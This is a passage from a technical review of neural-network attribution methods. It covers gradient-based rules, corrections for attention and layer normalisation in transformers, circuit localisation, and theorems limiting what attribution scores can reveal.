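Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives different attributions for the two networks, but this depends on the version of LRP. If the biases receive a share of the relevance, as in the rule that Ancona and colleagues analyse, LRP equals gradient times input and gives (3, −1) for both networks. If the biases receive none, LRP gives the same two attributions as DeepLIFT.

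Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet fail a more basic requirement here. When x₁ is 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 2 lowers the output from 2 to 0. But the signal reaching ReLU(x₂) is negative, so both methods block it and always give x₂ a score of zero.

### Rules that ignore the later layers

Guided backpropagation became popular because it produces sharp pictures of the object. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that it can produce them even from an untrained network. They proved that in a convolutional network with one hidden layer, random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, regardless of the class being explained.

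A random filter responds to an image patch only if it resembles the patch to some degree, so the average of all the filters that respond points in the direction of the patch. The ordinary gradient multiplies each of these filters by a random positive or negative weight from the next layer, and the sum is noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the filters add up to a copy of the patch. DeconvNet produces such a copy only when the network has max-pooling, which mostly selects the filters that responded.

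Trained networks keep some image patches and filter out others, but this filtering hardly depends on the class. Nie and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet images and compared each method's maps for two randomly chosen classes in a trained VGG-16. The maps differed much more for saliency than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. When they altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", the saliency map changed markedly, while the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

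In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a related fault in rules that pass back only positive contributions, including one common form of LRP. Under these rules, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. They proved that under mild conditions a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. Suppose each layer mixes two relevance scores in the proportions 0.6 and 0.4. Relevance of (1, 0) becomes (0.6, 0.4) after one layer, and (0, 1) becomes (0.4, 0.6). After five layers, both are (0.500, 0.500) to three decimals. The last layers determine which class the network predicts, but they can change little more than the overall scale of the relevance map at the pixels.

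Sixt and colleagues tested this on 200 images each for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. They started the backward pass from random vectors and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the altered rules. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the version of LRP that equals gradient times input. One LRP variant that weights negative contributions heavily converged less on VGG-16. DeepLIFT did not converge because positive and negative contributions can influence each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged as well.

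An altered rule therefore needs a reason beyond a better-looking heatmap. In transformers, the networks behind current language models, three parts give specific reasons to alter the rule.

### Normalisation

A transformer represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a vector. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation:

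yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean)/√(ε + variance)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Without it, doubling the vector would leave the result unchanged, so by Euler's theorem the gradient-times-input scores at the layer's input would add up to zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that with the constant, the fraction of the total that survives the layer is

ε/(ε + variance)

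With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, this is about one part in 100,000. Individual scores can still be large, but the positive and negative scores cancel. Skip connections carry part of the signal around the normalisation, so the scores for a whole transformer may not add up to zero.

IG satisfies completeness here, but a zero baseline causes a different problem. To see it, take a simplified normalisation without the centring, worked here:

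F = x₁/√(ε + x₁² + x₂²)

At (3, 4) with ε = 0.00001, the output is 0.6 and gradient times input gives (0.384, −0.384). On the line from (0, 0), the output reaches 99% of its final value within the first 0.5% of the distance. If IG is approximated using the gradient at the far end of each of 300 equal intervals, the scores add up to about 0.025 instead of 0.6, so a completeness check would reveal the error.

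Even the exact scores, (3.31, −2.71), are several times larger in magnitude than the output. Beyond the first stretch of the line, the output barely changes, but the derivatives are inversely proportional to the distance from zero. As a result, x₁'s score rises by 0.88 and x₂'s falls by 0.88 between 1% and 10% of the way along, and again between 10% and 100%. Each hundredfold reduction in ε adds another 0.88 to the magnitude of each score, without limit, but has almost no effect on the output for the actual input. Using another token's vector as the baseline usually avoids this by keeping the line away from zero.

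### Products inside attention

Attention lets each position in a text collect information from other positions. The network computes a query vector from the token at that position, and a key vector and a value vector from each token that position can use. The dot products of the query with the keys are the attention scores. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values.

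Attention multiplies queries by keys, which depend on the same input. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give a scalar example. With an input X = 3, a query 4·X = 12 and a key 5·X = 15, the product is 180. Setting X to zero removes all 180. But the derivative of 20·X² is 40·X = 120, so gradient times input gives 3·120 = 360, because it counts the effect of X once through the query and once through the key.

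Ancona and colleagues point out that DeepLIFT also loses completeness when a network multiplies activations, and give the function ReLU(x₁ − 1)·ReLU(x₂) as an example. At (3, 1), with a zero baseline, the output is 2. If DeepLIFT changes only the slopes of the ReLUs and uses ordinary derivatives for the product, its scores are (2, 2), which sum to 4.

In an attention head, the weights and the values depend on the same tokens. Ali and colleagues proved that, if the tokens and the attention scores are centred, the total of gradient times input changes across the head by a term proportional to the covariance between the tokens and the scores. They expect this covariance to be non-zero in practice, because the network computes the scores from the tokens.

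### Weights that shift when a position drops out

The softmax also hides components because lowering one attention score shifts weight to other positions, an effect Edin and colleagues call attention self-repair. Suppose three positions have attention scores of 5, 5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The first two share nearly all the weight, and the output is 0.997. Lowering the first score to 0 reduces the output by only 0.003, because the weight moves to the second position, which has the same value. Lowering both scores to 0 reduces the output by 0.330.

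The gradient is small for the same reason. Let sⱼ be the weight of position j and gⱼ the derivative of the model's output with respect to that weight. The derivative with respect to the attention score aⱼ is

∂F/∂aⱼ = sⱼ·Σₖ sₖ·(gⱼ − gₖ)

A position k contributes to the sum only if it has appreciable weight and affects the output differently from j. If all the positions with appreciable weight have the same effect, the derivative is nearly zero for each of them. In the example, gradient times input at the attention scores predicts a total loss of 0.017 instead of 0.330.

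This is saturation again. IG handles it if it starts from scores of (0, 0, 0), giving 0.165 to each of the first two positions. In a real network, IG usually starts from the input tokens, and the line between two sets of tokens may not pass through such evenly spread weights.

Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair in language models by selecting cases where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal effects. They found it in every input, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. In the cases they plotted, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

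### Three corrections

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants during the backward pass. Both layers then act as linear layers, where gradient times input preserves the total attribution. The change takes a few lines of code and no extra computation. However, the query gets a score of zero, so the result can show which tokens a head copied from but not what made it attend to them.

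AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, propagates relevance through the attention weights. At every product it gives half the relevance to each factor, which removes the double counting. In the example with 360, this gives the correct 180. For the softmax it uses gradient times input, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. This step does not preserve the total relevance. The same paper defends this on the grounds that a softmax, like a layer with a bias term, has a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero.

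Edin and colleagues combine the constant normalisation factor and the halving with a new rule for the softmax, and call the result gradient interaction modifications (GIM). For the backward pass only, they divide the attention scores by a temperature of 2 before applying the softmax, which spreads the weights more evenly. In the example above, the third position's weight rises from 0.003 to 0.039. Because this position has a different value from the first two, their gradients grow. The predicted loss rises from 0.017 to 0.19, or to 0.09 if the derivative includes division by the temperature. Both are closer to the true loss of 0.330.

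Edin and colleagues chose the new rule as a practical adjustment because it approximated the effect of removing several scores together. They acknowledge that this joint effect is not always the one wanted. If a change to the input would affect only one of two redundant positions, the small individual effect is correct. They also call the halving an oversimplification. If a component feeds only the query, the product is linear in that component and the ordinary gradient was already correct, so halving makes its score too small.

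### Locating circuits

The corrections matter most for research that tries to find a circuit, the part of a network responsible for one behaviour. The direct way to score a connection is to replace the signal it carries with the signal from a different prompt and record the change in the output. This takes one run of the model per connection, and large models have billions. Edge attribution patching estimates all the changes from a single backward pass:

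Score = (a − ã)·∂F/∂h

Here a is the signal on the original prompt, ã is the signal on the other prompt, and h is the input to the component that receives the signal. This is gradient times input with the other prompt as the baseline, so it has the faults described above. A variant replaces the gradient with an average of gradients, as IG does.

Edin and colleagues compared GIM with these methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The benchmark covers four models, from GPT-2 (120 million parameters) to Llama-3.1 (8 billion), and tasks such as arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and identifying who receives something in a sentence. The main measure, the circuit performance ratio, is the share of the full model's performance that a circuit retains, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

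| Method | Average ratio over 11 pairs of model and task |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.27 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 |
| The same with IG over the inputs | 1.56 |
| GIM | 2.13 |

GIM beat the IG variant on all eleven pairs. On GPT-2, where direct replacement is affordable, it scored 2.24 against 2.30 for replacement.

A ratio above 1 means that the circuit does better than the whole model, which can happen when it leaves out components that work against the right answer. The measure therefore rewards finding helpful components more than reproducing the model's behaviour. On the benchmark's second measure, the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the model's, GIM did only about as well as the IG variant. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling positive from negative contributions, a distinction that doesn't count in the second measure because it ranks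 components by absolute score.

They also scored input tokens, using seven language models and six datasets. One test removes the highest-scoring tokens and records the drop in the prediction. On yes-or-no questions with Llama-3.2 1B, gradient times input scored 0.18, IG 0.20, AttnLRP 0.66 and GIM 0.69. The two corrected methods, AttnLRP and GIM, scored close to each other and far above the two that use ordinary gradients. AttnLRP beat GIM on several other combinations of model and dataset.

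Removing one correction at a time supports the same conclusion. With Gemma-2 2B on the same questions, GIM's score fell from 0.59 to 0.09 without the halving, to 0.37 without the constant normalisation factor, and to 0.53 without the temperature rule. On Qwen-2.5 1.5B, removing the temperature rule often improved the score. Edin and colleagues also chose the temperature using two of the six datasets. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the two older corrections than for the temperature rule.

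Researchers have also begun to use altered gradients outside language. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) estimates which inputs a forecasting transformer's predictions depend on by averaging absolute gradient-times-input scores, computed with altered rules for attention and normalisation. It treats this average as a proxy for the average squared derivative, but the two can rank features differently because changing a feature's unit changes its derivative but not its gradient times input.

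### Scores that depend on how the function is written

Unlike ordinary gradients, the halving rule's attributions depend on how the network groups a product. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with x₁·x₂·x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network computes (x₁·x₂)·x₃, the rule first gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁·x₂, then splits the latter into 6 each for x₁ and x₂. If it computes x₁·(x₂·x₃), x₁ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. IG gives 8 to every feature in both cases.

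In linear attention, which omits the softmax, a program can multiply queries by keys first or keys by values first. You, Zeng and colleagues trained small linear-attention networks on images of handwritten digits and found that the two orders gave different attributions. Standard attention applies a softmax between the two multiplications, which fixes their order, so this example does not carry over to it.

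Holding a quantity constant also makes the score depend on how the network computes a function. If a network computes x² as a weight x times a value x, and the rule holds the weight constant, the score is x². If an activation function squares x instead, the score is 2x². Applying the rule therefore requires someone to decide which part of the calculation counts as a weight.

You, Zeng and colleagues also compared the rules of Ali and colleagues with AttnLRP on BERT, using two sets of film reviews. Ali and colleagues' simpler rules agreed better with the effect of removing one word at a time, especially when applied in the middle and later layers, although AttnLRP had done better in tests that add or remove many words. This result is ambiguous because of self-repair. When one word can make up for the loss of another, removing either word alone has little effect, so a method that agrees with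 single removals will miss both. Single removals are the right standard for measuring the effect of losing one word, but not for finding every word that supports the prediction.

Every new type of layer also requires its own altered rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes writing rules for elementary operations such as multiplication and addition, which would then cover any layer built from them. This saves work but does not by itself restore implementation invariance, because the rules can still give different attributions for (x₁·x₂)·x₃ and x₁·(x₂·x₃), which compute the same function but multiply in a different order.

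## Whether attributions answer questions about a model, from 2022

A loan applicant who sees a high score for income may want to know whether earning slightly more would help, while an engineer may want to know whether the model uses income at all. A method can satisfy every axiom and still not reveal either. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2022) proves that integrated gradients (IG) and SHAP can fail to do better than random guessing on questions like these.

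### Questions as tests between two hypotheses

The theorem treats a question as a choice between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near an input. For example, H₁ may say that raising a feature by up to 0.1 raises the output, and H₀ that it lowers the output. A test is a rule that looks at the scores and answers H₁ or H₀, possibly with the help of a coin toss. Two numbers measure how good it is:

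- **Sensitivity** is the lowest probability of answering H₁ among all models for which H₁ is true.
- **Specificity** is the lowest probability of answering H₀ among all models for which H₀ is true.

This sensitivity has nothing to do with the axioms sensitivity(a) and sensitivity(b). "All models" means a class of models that the user considers possible before seeing the scores. A perfect test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. A coin that ignores the scores and answers H₁ with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the method is complete and linear and the class is rich enough, every test satisfies

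specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no test beats the coin. A class is rich enough if its models can combine any relevant behaviour near the input with freely chosen values further away, where the baseline lies. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces meet this condition, and so do large enough ReLU networks.

### The proof, with one feature

Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and two models that are straight lines between the points in this table:

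| | x = 0 (baseline) | x = 0.9 | x = 1 (input) | x = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Model B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Raising x from 1 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. But both outputs rise by 1 between the baseline and the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. A test based on this score must therefore return H₁ with the same probability p for both models. Its sensitivity is at most p because of A, and its specificity is at most 1 − p because of B.

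The same construction can give both models any other score. Changing both models' outputs at the baseline from 0 to −4 raises both scores to 5, and changing them to 3 lowers both scores to −2. Neither change affects the models between 0.9 and 1.1.

For several features, we can use models of the form F = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). On these models, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy gives feature i the same score as IG, fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ). We can choose each fᵢ near xᵢ to make H₁ true, then adjust it farther away so that the scores equal a chosen list. We can also build a model with the same scores for which H₀ is true, so even a test that uses all n scores can't distinguish the two models.

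The theorem's proof requires the dummy axiom as well as completeness and linearity, though summaries usually mention only the latter two. Suppose a rule gives x₁ its partial derivative at the input and gives x₂ the rest of the change in output. This rule satisfies completeness and linearity, and its score for x₁ reveals the local slope exactly. It violates dummy because x₂ can receive a nonzero score even if the model's output doesn't depend on it. IG and the Shapley value satisfy all three axioms.

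The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores. Others have described it as a conflict between axioms. Sarpong and Commey write that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and a 2026 preprint on correlated features says that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although IG satisfies both.

### Spurious features and recourse

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to two common uses of attributions. One is finding spurious features, which a model relies on but shouldn't, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. Suppose a third model rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at x = 0.9 and then stays at 1. The feature's score at x = 1 is also 1, although small changes to the feature have no effect there. The other use is recourse, or finding a change that would improve a person's outcome. If B were a credit model and x were income, the applicant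 would see a positive score for income although earning slightly more would hurt the application.

A user may also ask whether the model depends on a feature anywhere. By the dummy axiom, a non-zero score means that it does, so a test that answers "used" whenever the score is not zero has a specificity of 1. Its sensitivity is 0, because a feature's effects can cancel and leave a score of zero. A test that always answers "not used" has the same specificity and sensitivity, but the first test detects many models that use the feature. A test can therefore do no better than random guessing in the theorem's sense and still give useful answers about many models.

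Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attribution scores are useful for trained networks, using eight datasets. IG and SHAP often performed close to random guessing at recourse and at detecting spurious features.

### Evaluating the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then answering it by evaluating the model repeatedly. In the example, the outputs at 1 and 1.1 are enough to tell A from B. For a question about a whole neighbourhood, one can sample inputs at random. If the output is below its current value in at least 5% of the neighbourhood, 59 random evaluations have a 95% chance of including such a point. This method has a known error rate and takes about as many evaluations as IG often needs for its integral.

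Rare behaviour takes more evaluations to find. If the output falls in only 0.1% of the neighbourhood, the same certainty requires 2,995. Testing each pixel of a 100 by 100 image separately takes at least 10,000, whereas IG scores all the pixels together. Direct evaluation also requires the user to have a question already. An engineer who doesn't yet know what to look for can use attributions to pick a few features and then test those directly.

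### Worst cases and trained networks

One reply is that the theorem covers models that training might never produce. Taimeskhanov and Garreau read the theorem as showing that a large positive score does not establish a feature's importance when the assumptions are too general. You et al. find the result unsurprising because they take it to mean that a linear model can't capture a highly non-linear one.

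This reply understates the theorem. Model B has only two linear pieces between the baseline and the input, and a single ReLU can produce the bend between them. The proof depends on the model being able to vary between the baseline and the neighbourhood of the input, and even a simple model can do this. A model's owner can also create a misleading case on purpose, as the manipulated models described earlier show.

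Restricting this freedom makes the scores informative again. In a linear model, the score wᵢ·(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) determines the slope wᵢ whenever the feature differs from its baseline. Limiting the slope also helps. Suppose it always lies between −1 and 1. A model that falls with a slope of −1 as the feature increases from 0.9 to 1, as B does, can rise by at most 0.9 before that, so its score is at most 0.8. A score above 0.8 rules out such a model.

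If the gradient is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, and the distance from baseline to input is D, the average slope that IG uses differs from the slope at the input by at most

½·L·D

An average slope larger than this in absolute value must therefore have the same sign as the local slope. For a deep network, known values of L may be far too large for this condition to help.

ReLU networks without bias terms are a more useful exception. With a zero baseline, their IG scores equal gradient times input, so dividing a score by the feature's value gives the derivative at the input. A test for the sign of that derivative therefore has a sensitivity and specificity of 1 for any nonzero feature, even though IG is complete and linear. The theorem doesn't apply because the output of such a network grows in proportion to the input along the line from zero, so it can't be varied freely there. This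 restriction is practical for some image classifiers, since the networks that Hesse and colleagues trained without biases lost little accuracy. The Shapley value doesn't allow the same test. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), it gives x₂ a score of ½, although the derivative with respect to x₂ is zero.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give a more general account, in which an explanation is informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of plausible functions. By this definition, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. They also derive conditions under which explanations become informative. How much a user can learn from the scores therefore depends on what they already know about the model.

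Recent evidence from trained models is mixed. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP, IG and gradient times input with the effects of direct interventions. Small models called probes made predictions from the features of a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a network's internal activations as many features, few of them active at once.

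Most of the apparent links between scores and causal effects were no longer significant after statistical correction. Scores for individual inputs contained some information about the direction of an effect, but averaging over inputs removed it. The scores also seemed to rank features by importance, but this reflected how active the features were. In a further test, attribution did well above chance at locating sentiment that the researchers had inserted, but it failed to locate deletions. Agreement between attribution methods did not predict whether they agreed with the interventions, so a user can't validate IG by checking that SHAP gives similar scores.

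### Questions about the baseline

Defenders of IG can also say that a score relative to a baseline is not meant to describe local behaviour. In the example, a score of 1 is correct for both A and B, because moving x from 0 to 1 raises both outputs by 1. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that attributions have meaning only relative to assumptions such as the choice of baseline.

This defence works for one feature. With several features, the scores can also fail to answer questions about the baseline. The functions x₁·x₂ and ½·(x₁² + x₂²), compared earlier, have the same IG scores at (1, 1) but change by different amounts when x₂ returns to zero. The defence therefore needs a question that IG does answer, namely how much of the total change each feature contributes along the straight line from the baseline to the input. An insurer itemising a premium may find this useful, but an applicant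 deciding what to change probably would not.

The user can instead choose the two end points to suit the question. Moving from 1 to 1.1 changes the output of A by 0.1 and the output of B by −0.1, so a complete method applied to this change distinguishes them. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) takes this approach for counterfactual explanations, which propose a specific change to the input. It divides the resulting difference in output among the features. For an applicant told to raise income and reduce debt, the total shows whether both changes together would help. The share for one change may include part of its interaction with the other, so it doesn't show the effect of making that change alone.

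### What the gradient can and cannot answer

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. At x = 1 it is 1 for A and −1 for B, which correctly distinguishes them. However, it describes a model only in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the input. Suppose another model has a slope of 1 from 0.99 to 1.01 and a slope of −1 from 1.01 to 1.1. Its gradient at x = 1 is the same as A's, but moving from 1 to 1.1 lowers its output by 0.08.

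For a positive slope g and a gradient with Lipschitz constant L, an increase of δ in the feature is certain to raise the output if

g > ½·L·δ

With g = 1 and δ = 0.1, L must be below 20. A user can therefore use the gradient to answer questions about a larger change only if they know that the slope can't vary too quickly.

Robustness and recourse also conflict, whether or not a method satisfies completeness. Fokkema and colleagues (2023) prove that no single attribution method can in general be both robust, meaning that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the scores, and recourse-sensitive, meaning that the scores point to a change in the input that would help achieve the desired output. They give counterexamples for methods including SHAP, IG and SmoothGrad.

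To see why, suppose a model with one feature, x, accepts applicants whose x is at most −1 or at least 1, and an applicant can change x by up to 1.2. Only an increase leads to acceptance at x = 0.5, and only a decrease does at x = −0.5, so a helpful score must be positive at 0.5 and negative at −0.5. If the score varies continuously, it is zero somewhere between these points. A zero score means no recommended change, even though any applicant there could be accepted by changing x. Fokkema and colleagues suggest allowing a set of several attributions, which could include both directions at x = 0.

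### Correlated features and many models

The results so far concern a given model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask whether one ranking of the features can be right for every model trained on the same data. They write φⱼ(f) for the overall importance of feature j in model f, such as its average absolute SHAP value over many inputs, and define three requirements:

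- **Faithful:** feature j ranks above feature k whenever φⱼ(f) is greater than φₖ(f).
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** for any two features, the ranking puts one above the other. This is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

They assume that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, one model gives j more importance and another gives k more. They call this the Rashomon property. The proof starts with a complete ranking, which must rank one of the two above the other, say j above k. Because the ranking is stable, it also ranks j above k for the model that gives k more importance, so it is not faithful to that model.

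The proof doesn't need completeness. A ranking faithful to one model puts j above k, and a ranking faithful to the other puts k above j, so no single ranking can be faithful to both. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging importance over many models and reporting a tie between interchangeable features, but under their definition a tie is not faithful to either model. A tie becomes acceptable if faithfulness only rules out reversing a model's order. Under that weaker definition, the contradiction needs all three requirements, and giving up completeness resolves it.

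Correlation between features matters only because it can lead training to produce models that rank them differently. Caraker and colleagues argue that if two features play the same role in the data and the training method treats them alike, each is equally likely to rank higher. The argument also requires that exact ties almost never occur, and they acknowledge that their proof of this step is informal. Correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In one set of lending data, an applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age was about three times as important.

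Caraker and colleagues checked their theory in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. The code contains 305 theorems and lemmas and 16 axioms. The central theorem uses none of the axioms, but it assumes the Rashomon property. Lean therefore confirms that models which disagree can't share a faithful ranking, which was hardly in doubt, but it can't check whether the axioms describe real training. For boosted trees, the axioms imply that at a correlation of 0.95 the dominant feature is used 10.26 times as often as the others in its group. The measured ratios were between 1.32 and 2.62, depending on the depth of the trees.

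The experiments give better evidence that retraining changes rankings. Among 50 boosted-tree models trained on a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48% of comparisons between models. Neural networks were less stable than boosted trees overall. Across 20 networks, 380 of the 435 pairs of features changed order in more than 10% of comparisons. Repeating the SHAP estimate 20 times for a single network produced this much instability in only 47 pairs, so estimation error explains little of the instability. Some of the rest may come from differences in the data, because each training run used a different train-test split.

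Attribution scores can differ between training runs and still be correct for each model. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are almost equal in the data, and two training runs produce the models F = x₁ and G = x₂. With a zero baseline, the IG scores at (1, 1) are (1, 0) for F and (0, 1) for G. Both sets of scores are correct because the models use different features. The two scores add up to 1 for each model, so the pair's total is stable even though the individual scores are not.

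Averaging the two lists gives (½, ½). By linearity, these are the IG scores of the averaged model ½·(x₁ + x₂), so they would be the right explanation if the user deployed that model. But Caraker and colleagues leave the deployed model unchanged, and they average absolute values, so the result may not be the averaged model's IG scores. For example, if F = 2x₁ − x₂ and G = 2x₂ − x₁, averaging the signed scores at (1, 1) gives (½, ½), while averaging their absolute values gives (1½, 1½).

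Whether an explanation describes one model or many matters most when it affects a person. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with several correlated kinds of income and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on the model. A regulator using the data to study default should therefore be wary of any single model's feature ranking, but an applicant refused by one model needs that model's reasons, even if another training run would have produced different ones.
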